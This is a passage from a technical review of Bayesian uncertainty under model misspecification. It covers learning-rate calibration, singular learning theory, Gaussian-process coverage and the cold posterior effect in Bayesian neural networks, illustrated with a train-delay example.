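A harder test used data from a log-normal distribution, which has a long right tail, and a gamma model whose tail is too thin. With 400 observations, the upper limits performed as follows:

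| Stated level | Coverage, ordinary Bayes | Coverage after calibration | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.2% | 90.8% | 0.67 |
| 95% | 87.6% | 94.3% | 0.51 |
| 99% | 93.9% | 98.9% | 0.32 |

The method corrected every limit, but each limit needed a different learning rate, so no single calibrated forecast is right across its whole range. Wu and Martin say they do not expect to recover the true distribution. A more flexible model that averages many simple distributions was calibrated about equally well at all three levels without adjustment.

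### Making the forecast the target

The predictively oriented posterior of McLatchie and colleagues, which scores the averaged forecast directly, takes a more radical approach. With p_q for the forecast averaged under a distribution q of θ, it is the q that minimises

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log p_q(y_i)+\frac{1}{n}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi).$$

For the irregular train, the best q is a normal distribution centred on the true mean with variance 3. Adding the model's own variance of 1 gives the correct forecast variance of 4. The posterior variance stays at 3 however many days the system observes, so the posterior now describes the mixture of candidates that best reproduces the data rather than uncertainty about the mean delay. The method cannot help with the punctual train, because the model's forecasts for it are already too wide.

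McLatchie and colleagues prove that, in large enough samples and under regularity conditions, their forecasts are closer to the truth on average than those of the corresponding generalised posterior whenever some mixture of candidates beats the best single one. If a mixture reproduces the true distribution exactly, the coverage of their forecast intervals also approaches the stated level. If no mixture does, some error remains and the forecasts are generally not calibrated, though their experiments suggest that coverage is roughly right when that error is small. In one simulated regression, a coefficient was +2 or −2 with equal probability for each observation. No single coefficient can describe such data, but a mixture of two can, and the new posterior represented both values.

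This aim conflicts with that of SafeBayes. In the regression with easy points, a mixture of bad candidates forecast well, and SafeBayes lowered the learning rate to break up that mixture. A predictively oriented posterior would favor such a mixture, which suits a user who wants good probability forecasts but not one who wants to know the coefficients. This posterior is also harder to compute, because it has no formula even for simple models, and each new observation requires solving the whole problem again instead of updating the previous answer.

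Predictive Bayesian inference has a similar name but a different purpose. It needs no prior or likelihood, only a rule for forecasting the next observation from the previous ones. The user applies the rule repeatedly to simulate a long future, calculates the quantity of interest from the completed data, and treats the variation between simulations as uncertainty. Frazier and Wang (2026), in *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference*, prove that the answers converge to a value that depends on the forecasting rule, and that coverage of the true value can be anywhere from 100% to nearly zero. For the train with exponential delays, a rule that forecasts from a normal distribution simulates a future with a median of about one minute, but the real median is 0.69 minutes. Frazier and Wang propose comparing the rule's simulated data with the observed data before trusting its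 intervals.

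## Do these theorems hold for wide, overparameterised networks?

A neural network calculates its output in layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. The weights are the network's parameters, and the width is the number of units in a layer. A network is overparameterised if it has more weights than there are observations. A Bayesian neural network puts a prior on the weights and averages its predictions over their posterior.

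The Bernstein-von Mises theorem does not describe a wide network's posterior, because such a network violates most of the theorem's conditions. Parts of safe-Bayes theory still apply, and other theorems cover infinitely wide networks and a few finite ones. Those other theorems show that the prior can make intervals too narrow or too wide even with unlimited data.

### Is a wide network misspecified at all?

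Wide networks can still be misspecified. With enough units, a network can approximate almost any continuous relation between the inputs and the average outcome, but other parts of the model can still be wrong.

Suppose the train system uses a network to predict delays from the weather and the time of day, but still assumes a standard deviation of 1 minute when the real one is 2 minutes. Even if the network learns the right average for every kind of day, its 95% forecast interval will contain only about 67% of delays. Widening the network does not help, because its weights affect only the average. A second output could learn the noise level, but a bell curve would still understate the risk of very long delays.

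The network's likelihood also treats observations as independent. If one storm delays forty trains, the system counts the delays as forty separate pieces of evidence. This narrows the posterior as copied records do, whatever the size of the network.

A mismatch between training and use is a different problem from misspecification. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) studies cases in which the inputs change after training but their relation to the outcome does not. The network may be able to represent that relation exactly, so it need not be misspecified, but the training data may not show which of its many weight settings is right.

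### Which conditions fail

The Bernstein-von Mises theorem requires a single best parameter value, θ*. A network generally has many, because swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the output unchanged, as Plummer (2026) notes in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*. Ten units in a layer can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. This symmetry alone would do little harm, because the posterior could consist of many identical normal peaks that all give the same predictions.

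Continuous redundancy is more serious. A common nonlinear function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying all the weights into a ReLU unit by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number does not change the network's output, so the equally good settings form a curve. Because the fit is constant along that curve, V has no inverse, and both the theorem's posterior covariance, V⁻¹/n, and the sandwich covariance are undefined.

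The theorem also assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as data accumulate, whereas engineers usually build larger networks for larger datasets. Katsevich (2023), in *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*, relaxes this condition for generalised linear models. The number of observations must be large compared with the square of the number of parameters, up to a model-dependent factor, whereas the best earlier condition used the cube. Even if a network met all the other conditions, 10,000 weights would need far more than 100 million observations. Melev and Kauermann point out that machine-learning datasets have at best about as many observations as the model has parameters, which they say makes the theorem's applicability "limited, if not void".

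One experiment shows how far the weights can depart from the classical picture. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, trained networks to predict properties of molecules, with a posterior only on the weights of the output layer. When they raised the share of the training data from 1% to 20%, the average posterior standard deviation of those weights grew from 0.05 to 0.11, yet the predictions became more certain. The variance of a prediction is roughly

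$$\sum_i z_i^2\,\sigma_i^2,$$

where zᵢ is the output of the last hidden unit i and σᵢ is the posterior standard deviation of its weight. With more data, the networks increasingly relied on units whose weights had a small σᵢ. The posterior was an approximation that treated the weights as independent, and the earlier layers changed during training, so the experiment does not contradict the theorem. It does show that the spread of the weights can be a poor guide to the uncertainty of a forecast.

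### What replaces the normal limit

A model is singular when many parameter settings give the same predictions, so that V is not invertible. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed a theory of such models, called singular learning theory. Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, illustrate it with a tiny network that has two weights:

$$y = a\,\tanh(bx)+\text{noise}.$$

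The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve that is zero at zero. Suppose the true output is zero for every input, so y is pure noise. The network then fits perfectly whenever a = 0 or b = 0. These settings form a cross, and near its centre the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth is proportional to a²b². In a regular model with two parameters, the divergence would be bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point.

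The shape matters because the posterior concentrates where the divergence is below about 1/n, and far more of the prior lies near a cross than near a single point. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that in the regular case the posterior occupies a ball with a radius of about 1/√n, whose prior volume is of order n^(−d/2) for d parameters. Suppose a and b are each uniform between −1 and 1, and n is 10,000, so 1/√n is 0.01. About 0.008% of the prior lies within 0.01 of the centre of the square, but 5.6% lies near the cross, where the product ab is between −0.01 and 0.01.

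Watanabe's theorem generalises this. It changes the coordinates so that, in each of finitely many regions, the divergence becomes a product of powers. For large n, the posterior density in a region is then approximately proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-n\,\xi_1^{2k_1}\cdots\xi_d^{2k_d}\right)\,\big|\xi_1^{h_1}\cdots\xi_d^{h_d}\big|\;b(\xi),$$

where ξ stands for the new coordinates, the exponents k and h are whole numbers, and b is a smooth positive function. This replaces the bell curve of the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. The smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) over all coordinates and regions is the learning coefficient, λ. It equals d/2 in a regular model and is never larger than that when the model contains the truth. For the cross, both k's are 1 and both h's are 0, so λ is 1/2, whereas a regular model with two parameters has a λ of 1.

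The coefficient also determines the quality of forecasts, because the posterior predictive's divergence from the truth is, on average, about λ/n. Redundant weights can therefore do little harm to forecast accuracy. According to Wei and Lau, a single best-fitting setting of the weights can forecast much worse than the posterior predictive, although in regular models the difference disappears as data accumulate.

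However, an average forecast error of λ/n does not measure how often an interval contains the truth, so this is not a coverage theorem. Wei and Lau also assume that some setting of the weights gives the true distribution exactly, so the result does not apply to a network with the wrong noise model. Their plots suggest that the normal limit can be a poor approximation even away from a singularity. When the true a and b were both nonzero, the posterior was still far from normal after 5,000 observations.

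Plummer handles redundancy by studying only quantities that depend on the model's predictions, not on how the weights encode them. A user can still ask whether an interval covers the correct output for a given input, even if no single weight has a correct value. Plummer also varied the learning rate in three singular models, including an overparameterised network. Lowering the rate mainly widens the posterior in a regular model with plenty of data, but in the singular models the posterior's structure sometimes changed sharply over a narrow range of rates.

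### Two sensors that always agree

A linear model with two weights shows what happens to uncertainty when the data cannot settle a parameter. Suppose the train system predicts the delay, relative to its usual value, from two track sensors with readings x₁ and x₂:

$$y = a\,x_1+b\,x_2+\text{noise}.$$

During training, both sensors always give the same reading, either 1 or −1. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, as the model assumes, and each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

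Since x₁ = x₂, the output is always (a + b)x₁. The data therefore determine the sum a + b, whose posterior variance is 1/(n + ½) after n days. The difference a − b never affects the likelihood, so it keeps its prior variance of 2. The matrix V has a 1 in every position and no inverse. Any prediction combines the two parts:

$$a x_1+b x_2=(a+b)\,\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+(a-b)\,\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}.$$

The standard deviation of the predicted average therefore depends on whether the sensors agree:

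| Sensor readings | Before training | After 100 days | After 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.41 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 and −1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Uncertainty persists only for inputs unlike the training data, as a user would want, but the prior alone determines its size. Suppose that only the first sensor matters, with a = 2 and b = 0. If the second sensor fails and reads 0 while the first reads 1, the correct prediction is 2. The system predicts about 1, because it divides the effect equally between the sensors. Its 95% interval extends 1.39 on either side, so it contains 2. If the priors had a standard deviation of 0.1, the interval would extend only 0.14 and fall far short of 2. No amount of training data with matching sensors could show which prior was better.

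Lowering the learning rate does not help with this. If the real noise had a standard deviation of 2, a rate of 1/4 would correct the interval for a + b, as it did for the train's mean delay. It would leave the interval for a − b unchanged, because the rate only weakens the likelihood, which contains no information about a − b.

The same thing happens in any overparameterised linear model. With p weights and n observations, the data can determine at most n combinations of weights. If the weights have independent normal priors with equal variances, at least p − n combinations keep their prior distribution.

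### The same problem in image classifiers

Izmailov and colleagues prove a similar result for the first layer of a network. If all the training inputs satisfy some linear equation, such as x₁ = x₂, the matching combination of first-layer weights keeps its Gaussian prior. In handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are black in every training image. The network multiplies their weights by zero, so the training data give no information about those weights. If noise later brightens the corners, the network multiplies the new values by weights drawn from the prior.

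In the linear sensor model, this widens the interval without moving the average prediction. In a network, it can also distort the average. Suppose a ReLU unit receives an input of 1 through a weight that still has a standard normal prior. The unit's average output is 0.40, but its output at the prior's most likely weight, 0, would be 0. This difference carries through to later layers.

The effect can be large. Izmailov and colleagues compared a Bayesian average with the single weight setting of highest posterior density, which standard training with a penalty on large weights approximates. They tested a ResNet-20 network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The Bayesian average was more than 5% more accurate on ordinary test images, but on heavily pixelated ones it was right only 44% of the time, against 69% for the single setting. The researchers stress that the posterior fails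 here because it does not concentrate, whereas earlier work on Bayesian averaging studied posteriors that concentrate on a bad candidate.

They also propose a prior with very little variance in the directions in which the training inputs never vary. This prior improved accuracy on most kinds of altered image, but it is a problem for a system that uses its uncertainty. In the sensor example, it would hold a − b close to zero, so the system would report almost no uncertainty when a sensor failed.

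### What carries over from safe-Bayes

The central condition limits how often a worse candidate can beat the best one by luck. It compares the probability densities the candidates assign to outcomes, so it does not matter how many weight settings produce the same density. In the sensor example, V has no inverse, but the condition still holds for learning rates up to 1/σ², where σ² is the real noise variance. This is the same limit as in the one-parameter train model.

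Grünwald and Mehta's concentration bound does not require V either. It depends on the information complexity, which in a singular model shrinks roughly like λ log n/(ηn), where λ is the learning coefficient and replaces half the number of parameters. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) develops bounds of this kind for generalised posteriors, and these bounds hold in finite samples as well as in the limit.

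For networks, *The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA* (Bieringer, Kasieczka and colleagues, 2023) bounds the prediction error of generalised posteriors that use squared error as the loss. The bound does not require normal noise or depend on V. For deep networks and a broad class of target functions, the error shrinks at the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

These results still do not give users a learning rate, because de Heide and colleagues' proof that a suitable one exists applies to generalised linear models but not to networks. The results also do not guarantee coverage.

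Computation is the larger obstacle. With 25 learning rates and the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, SafeBayes would need 1.25 million posteriors. Izmailov and colleagues drew posterior samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but slow simulation method, and even for small networks an experiment took them several hours on eight graphics processors. If each posterior took an hour on average, SafeBayes would take more than 140 years on the same hardware.

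Faster methods can change the posterior. Bieringer and colleagues study a sampler that proposes new weights and then accepts or rejects them. If the accept-or-reject step uses a small batch of data, the sampler draws from a posterior that reflects only as much information as one batch contains. This effectively lowers the learning rate without the user choosing to. They derive a correction that brings the result closer to the intended posterior.

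### Infinitely wide networks

Networks become easier to analyse when their width goes to infinity. Consider a network with one hidden layer of H units:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}a_h\,\varphi(w_h^{\top}x).$$

Here φ is the nonlinear function, and all the weights have independent normal priors, with variance 1 for the aₕ. The output is a sum of many independent contributions, so by the central limit theorem it becomes normal as H grows. Outputs at several inputs become jointly normal, which makes the distribution over functions a Gaussian process. Its kernel, k(x, x′), is the covariance between the outputs at x and x′, which here equals the prior average of φ(wᵀx)φ(wᵀx′). *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) traces the connection between wide networks and Gaussian processes to work by Radford Neal in 1996. The connection also holds for deeper networks.

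The weights disappear from the problem, and with them the redundancy. With normal noise of variance σ², the posterior for f at an input x is normal with

$$\text{mean } k_x^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y,\qquad \text{variance } k(x,x)-k_x^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_x,$$

where K contains the kernel's values for all pairs of training inputs, k_x contains its values between x and each training input, and I is the identity matrix. The observed outcomes y do not appear in the variance. If the kernel and noise level are fixed in advance, the stated uncertainty about f is the same however badly the outcomes contradict the model.

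The two-sensor model is also a Gaussian process, with kernel x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′. When the sensors read 1 and −1, the kernel between that input and every training input is zero, so the variance there stays at its prior value of 2.

### When Gaussian-process intervals are too wide

Yang, Bhattacharya and Pati (2017) prove in *Frequentist coverage and sup-norm convergence rate in Gaussian process regression* that intervals from a Gaussian process posterior can remain slightly too wide no matter how much data there is. They assume normal noise with a known variance, and a prior that favours functions rougher than the true one. For a single input spread evenly between 0 and 1, the coverage of a 95% interval approaches 97.6% if the prior's smoothness is 2 and 96.9% if it is 3.

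Splitting the function into waves of increasing frequency shows why. Suppose the data measure the size of each wave with variance σ²/n. The posterior mean multiplies that measurement by a shrinkage factor ν, which is close to 1 for slow waves and close to 0 for fast ones. The posterior variance of the wave's size is νσ²/n, but the posterior mean varies between datasets with a variance of only ν²σ²/n. The extra posterior variance allows for the bias that shrinkage may cause. If the true function is smoother than functions drawn from the prior, this bias is negligible and the allowance makes the interval too wide. For a prior smoothness of 2, the posterior mean's variance, added up over all the waves, is three quarters of the posterior variance. A 95% interval therefore extends 2.26 of the posterior mean's standard deviations on either side instead of 1.96, so its coverage is 97.6%.

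This small surplus would not make up for a wrong noise model. If the real noise had twice the assumed standard deviation, coverage would be about 74% by the same calculation.

### When they mislead

A Gaussian process can be badly overconfident even when its noise model is right. Hadji and Szabó (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, study a slightly modified version of the squared exponential kernel, one of the most widely used kernels, which favours extremely smooth functions. They choose the kernel's scale by maximising the marginal likelihood. Their credible set is a ball of functions around the posterior mean that contains 95% of the posterior probability.

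They prove that its coverage tends to zero for every function in a large class, called self-similar, whose waves shrink at a steady polynomial rate. Enlarging the ball by a fixed factor does not help, nor does enlarging it by a factor that grows with the data more slowly than √(log n).

The prior variances of the waves fall exponentially, much faster than the squares of their real sizes. Suppose the i-th wave has size i^(−1.5) and the noise variance for each wave is 1/10,000. The marginal likelihood is then highest at a scale of about 2. At that scale, the posterior for the 30th wave has a mean of almost exactly zero and a standard deviation of 0.0004, but the wave's real size is 0.006, about 15 posterior standard deviations away. The data are too noisy to measure such a small wave, so the posterior is concentrated near zero because of the prior.

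Hadji and Szabó propose either enlarging the ball by a factor proportional to log n or adjusting how the scale is chosen. Both remedies work for large classes of functions, including the self-similar ones. For exceptionally smooth functions, which suit this kernel, a fixed enlargement is enough.

No method can avoid assumptions of this kind. Hadji and Szabó explain that it is generally impossible to build sets, Bayesian or otherwise, that have guaranteed coverage and are also as small as possible for every degree of smoothness. A coverage theorem must therefore restrict the functions it covers, and the restriction concerns details too fine for the data to show.

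### Coverage in finite networks

Bieringer and colleagues call coverage for finite networks "a longstanding open problem". They prove a partial result for networks with one hidden layer, using distances between weights, not between predictions, to set the size of the credible set. Two weight settings can be far apart and still give the same predictions, so their result is less direct than a guarantee for ordinary credible sets of predictions.

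Franssen and Szabó (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks*, make the problem manageable by treating only the last layer as uncertain:

1. Split the data into two parts and train a network on the first.
2. Remove the last layer and keep the outputs of the final hidden units as fixed features.
3. Put a prior on the weights that combine these features, and compute their posterior from the second part.

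They prove that the resulting credible balls reach their stated coverage once enlarged by a logarithmic factor. Some such enlargement seemed necessary in their simulations. The proof assumes that the noise is normal with a known variance, that the smoothness of the true function is known, and that training comes close to the best possible fit. It also requires the features to be nearly orthogonal, roughly meaning that they do not duplicate one another.

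The last assumption rules out a simple way for the system to become overconfident. Suppose someone adds a layer with a single unit just before the output, and this unit passes on the original prediction. The network's predictions stay the same, at least if they are never negative, but the Bayesian part now has one uncertain weight instead of many, so its posterior becomes very narrow. Two networks that make identical predictions can therefore have very different uncertainty estimates.

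The main theorem does not cover overparameterised networks. With 10,000 observations, one input and a true function of smoothness 1, its assumptions give a network with about 22 features and 200 nonzero weights. Franssen and Szabó expect the approach to extend to networks without this restriction on the number of nonzero weights.

### Overparameterised linear models

The theorems are more complete for linear models with more weights than observations. Wakayama and Imaizumi (2023), in *Bayesian Analysis for Over-parameterized Linear Model via Effective Spectra*, prove that the posterior approaches a truncated normal distribution, a substitute for the Bernstein-von Mises limit. They assume that the linear model is correct and the noise is normal. They use half of the data to find the directions in which the inputs vary most, and their prior confines the weights to those directions. With the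 two sensors, the only such direction is a = b. The posterior would then assign probability 1 to the sensors having equal weights, so the system would report no uncertainty about the average delay for readings of 1 and −1.

*CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* (2025) considers regressions in which the signal is too weak for the data to overwhelm the prior. If the prior matches the real distribution of the weights, 95% intervals have 95% coverage on average over the weights. The paper also derives the coverage when the prior is wrong. In the sensor example, suppose the real weights vary across many such systems with a standard deviation of 2, while the prior assumes 1. The 95% intervals for a − b then cover the true difference in 67% of the systems. Coverage was the same for the train with the wrong noise level, but here the error is in the prior and more data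 cannot reveal it.

A random-features model is closer to a network. It has a hidden layer with fixed random weights and learns only the output weights. *Asymptotics of Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation in Random Features Regression* (Baek, Berchuck and Mukherjee, 2023) compares the variance of the model's forecasts with the prediction error of its most probable weights. The two agree when observations far outnumber features. When features far outnumber observations, whether they agree depends on the signal-to-noise ratio and changes abruptly at a critical value.

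### How far real networks are from the limit

In the standard infinite-width limit, the kernel depends only on the network's design and the prior. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) explains that the network therefore does not learn features. Features are intermediate quantities suited to the task, such as the edges and shapes that help to recognise an object. Practical networks do learn features, and many researchers consider this a major reason why these networks succeed.

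A related limit describes networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method, which adjusts the weights in steps to reduce the error. If the network is wide enough, its weights barely move from their starting values, and its predictions match those of a regression with another fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested how wide a network must be for this to hold. They measured how much a network's response to small weight changes varies near its starting point. In the limit, it should vary very little. A network with one hidden layer and only 16 training points failed their criterion even at a width of ten million. An image classifier missed the criterion by many orders of magnitude, and more data made the result worse.

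They also tested the uncertainty estimates in a task where a system repeatedly chooses an action and sees the reward. The system favours actions with a high predicted reward or high uncertainty, and theory based on the limit prescribes how much weight to give the uncertainty. The prescribed weight grew so large that the system was too cautious. It kept exploring, made little use of what it had learned, and often did no better than choosing at random. Increasing the network's width from 100 to 1,024 had no visible effect. A small constant weight worked best, and tuning the scale of the uncertainty by marginal likelihood came close. Wenger and colleagues note that their results concern one way of scaling the network's weights and do not rule out a good theory of wide networks.

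In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025), Liu, Tai and colleagues found a similar mismatch in prediction errors. When they added a layer to a network and updated the kernel to match, the network's error and the kernel's error did not change in the same way. A kernel that does not account for training predicted about as well as the tangent kernel.

Other limits keep feature learning. One shrinks the output weights faster as the width grows, so the network has to change its features to fit the data. Another lets the amount of data grow in proportion to the width. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats feature learning as a change in the kernel in response to the data, but notes that networks with several nonlinear layers have been very hard to analyse. *Beyond NNGP* finds a form of feature learning even at infinite width by studying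 rare events that the Gaussian-process limit ignores.

Coverage is harder to guarantee when the kernel adapts to the data. Hadji and Szabó's intervals failed when just one number in the kernel was set using the data, and a network that learns features adjusts far more than that. Franssen and Szabó avoid part of the difficulty by learning the features from one half of the data and the uncertainty from the other, whereas a posterior over all the weights uses the same data for both.

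## Why did Bayesian networks predict better with a sharpened posterior?

Experiments from 2020 onwards found that Bayesian neural networks often predicted better with a posterior sharper than the one Bayes' rule gives, a result called the cold posterior effect. Safe-Bayes, by contrast, flattens the posterior when the model is wrong, and these networks are almost always wrong in some respect. The cold posterior effect has several causes, most of which leave the ordinary posterior underconfident about familiar inputs.

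### Temperature and the learning rate

The experiments describe sharpening with a temperature T, a term from physics:

$$\pi_T(\theta\mid y)\;\propto\;\big[\,p(y\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,\big]^{1/T}.$$

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Lower temperatures give a cold posterior and higher ones a warm posterior. As the temperature approaches 0, all the probability moves to the weight settings with the highest posterior density.

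This formula raises both the prior and the likelihood to the power 1/T. Tempering only the likelihood gives the generalised posterior with learning rate η = 1/T, so a cold posterior corresponds to a rate above 1. If the prior is normal, cooling the whole posterior is the same as using η = 1/T and multiplying the prior variance by T. For the train system after 24 days with an average delay of one minute, cooling the whole posterior to T = 1/4 keeps the mean at 0.96 and halves the standard deviation to 0.1. Tempering only the likelihood, which is equivalent to entering every delay four times, gives almost the same standard deviation but moves the mean to 0.99.

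SafeBayes could not have found a cold posterior, because its grid of learning rates stops at 1. Extending the grid would not have been a good test, because in large samples of train delays the SafeBayes score keeps improving as the learning rate η rises. The algorithm would pick the highest rate in any grid, even for the irregular train, which needs a rate of 1/4. The theory behind safe-Bayes does allow rates above 1 when the model overstates the noise, as the model does for the punctual train.

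### The experiments of 2020

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) tested a ResNet-20 on the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and a text network, a CNN-LSTM, on IMDB film reviews. They sampled the networks' weights with stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo, which follows gradients computed from small batches of data and adds random noise at each step. They then averaged the sampled networks' predictions.

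At T = 1, the ResNet-20 average classified 88.2% of test photographs correctly, compared with 92.2% for a single network with ordinary training. Accuracy and log-loss improved substantially at temperatures below 1/10, and even at 1/10,000 the average beat the single network. For the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Lowering the temperature also brought the confidence of the predictions closer to their accuracy on both test sets.

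Wenzel and colleagues pointed out that many earlier papers had used cold posteriors with little comment, two of them by accident. They knew of no published Bayesian network that performed well at T = 1.

They first suspected their sampler. On small networks with data generated from the model itself, T = 1 was best, and the sampler's results matched those of the more accurate Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). Changing the batch size did not remove the effect, and they estimated that averaging more networks wouldn't either. The remaining possible causes were the likelihood and the prior. A typical network drawn from their prior put nearly all photographs into the same few classes, which no one would expect before seeing the data. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, so they left the cause open.

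### Augmented photographs

A year later, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran HMC on networks of the same kinds in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). They used 512 specialised processors and the whole training set at every step. At T = 1, the Bayesian average got 89.6% of CIFAR-10 test photographs right, compared with 83.4% for a single network and 88.5% for an average of 50 separately trained ones. On the film reviews, T = 1 gave better accuracy and log-loss than any other temperature they tried.

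The main difference was data augmentation. Wenzel's group had trained the ResNet on randomly flipped and shifted versions of each photograph, as engineers usually do, whereas the HMC runs used only the originals. To isolate this, Izmailov and colleagues reran the earlier group's code on CIFAR-10 with and without augmentation. They also tried two ways of rescaling the signals inside the network, batch normalisation and filter response normalisation:

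| Augmentation | Normalisation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log-loss, T = 1 | Log-loss, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Batch | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Yes | Filter response | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| No | Batch | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| No | Filter response | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Cooling helped only when the data was augmented, but the best result in the table combines augmentation with a cold posterior, so someone who only wanted accurate predictions would still have had a reason to cool.

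Augmentation weakens the likelihood because of how training code counts the extra versions. If there are K versions of a photograph, the code averages their log-likelihoods, so the photograph contributes

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}p(\text{label}\mid\text{version }k,\theta)^{1/K}.$$

Each version therefore counts as only 1/K of an observation. According to *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues showed in 2022 that this undercounting makes the network fit its training data too loosely, and that a cold posterior compensates. If the versions were independent photographs, the right temperature would be 1/K. But a flipped photograph of a cat is not independent of the original, as researchers quoted in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021) point out, so the right correction is smaller and hard to calculate.

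Data augmentation cannot fully explain why sharpening the posterior improves predictions. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* also describes a model that handles augmentation in a more principled way and still predicts better when its posterior is cooled. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification* (2022), augmentation slightly reduced the effect.

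### Labels with less noise than the model expects

Aitchison (2020), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, attributed the better predictions to the way people build image datasets. The makers of CIFAR-10 told their labellers to leave out doubtful photographs and then checked every label. In his model, a photograph enters the dataset only if S people independently give it the same label. If the network gives one person a 90% chance of saying "cat", the chance that three people all say it is 0.9³, or 73%. The correct likelihood is therefore the ordinary one raised to the power S, which is the same as using a learning rate of S.

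Aitchison tested this in three ways:

- **Galaxy images.** About 50 volunteers had classified each image in the Galaxy Zoo 2 collection. For networks trained and tested on the images with the most agreement, cooling cut the error rate by a factor of about three. For a random selection, the change was only about 20%.
- **Many labels per photograph.** With about 50 people's labels for each CIFAR-10 photograph, instead of one, the effect almost disappeared.
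- **Wrong labels.** Adding random errors to the CIFAR-10 labels weakened the effect and eventually reversed it.

The second test is weaker than it looks, because 50 labels make the likelihood 50 times stronger, which is nearly the same as cooling. Aitchison acknowledges this but argues that a Bayesian should use all the labels anyway. The galaxy test is more convincing, because both sets of images had the same augmentation, so augmentation alone cannot explain the difference between them. But CIFAR-10 is just as carefully curated when used without augmentation, and Izmailov's group found that cooling made predictions worse in that case. Curation may therefore matter mainly when something else also weakens the likelihood.

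Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, made the more general argument that standard network priors imply labels are noisier than they are. For example, if one person says that a handwritten digit is a 7, a second person will almost certainly agree. The paper illustrated the consequences with a Gaussian process regression in which the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. When the model assumed 0.1, T = 1 gave the best forecasts. When it assumed 1, a cold posterior was best, and when it assumed 0.01, a warm one was.

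The model of the punctual train also assumes too much noise. In this regression, the temperature also multiplies the noise variance in the forecast, so T = 1/4 would correct the train's forecasts. Changing only the learning rate would barely affect them in a large sample. Classification has no separate noise setting, and cooling the posterior over the weights makes the predicted labels more certain. Adlam and colleagues also found the cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 in a Gaussian process classifier that corresponds to an infinitely wide network. They sampled that posterior without small batches, so batch noise did not cause the effect there.

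### Priors, and a test without photographs

Researchers still disagree about how much of the effect comes from the prior. Izmailov's group got good results at T = 1 over a wide range of prior variances, and the shape of the prior made little difference. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) treats the effect as a reason to question both priors and approximation methods, and cites evidence that the effect depends on the network's architecture.

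van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, looked for the effect in Q-learning, where neither augmentation nor curated labels could explain it. In Q-learning, a system learns by trial and error to estimate the total future reward of each action. Their Bayesian version samples a network from the posterior, acts on its estimates for a while and then samples another. Uncertainty makes the system try different actions, so one would expect an overconfident posterior to stop it exploring too soon.

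Cooling nevertheless improved scores in simplified Atari games, including the game used to tune the system at T = 1. An average of networks at T = 0 also did better in Deep Sea, a task designed to require exploration.

The weights of trained networks had heavier tails than a normal distribution. A Laplace prior, which also has heavier tails, improved the results at T = 1. A prior learned from networks trained on other tasks improved them further and almost closed the gap with T = 0 in three games. The better priors hardly changed the results at T = 0, which is good evidence that the prior was partly responsible for the gap.

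The evidence about the likelihood is harder to interpret. The model assumed normally distributed errors in its estimates of future reward, and statistical tests rejected this in every environment. When van der Vaart and colleagues replaced the normal distribution with one fitted to the errors of a trained system, T = 1 beat T = 0 in every game but one, where the system learned nothing. But every version with the fitted likelihood scored well below the versions that changed only the prior, apparently because the new likelihood was hard to optimise. T = 1 therefore caught up partly because T = 0 got worse.

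### When the approximation is at fault

A cold posterior can help even if the prior and likelihood are both correct. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, prove this for linear regression with mean-field variational inference, a common variational approximation that treats the weights as independent. It understates the spread of the weights but can overstate the spread of the predictions.

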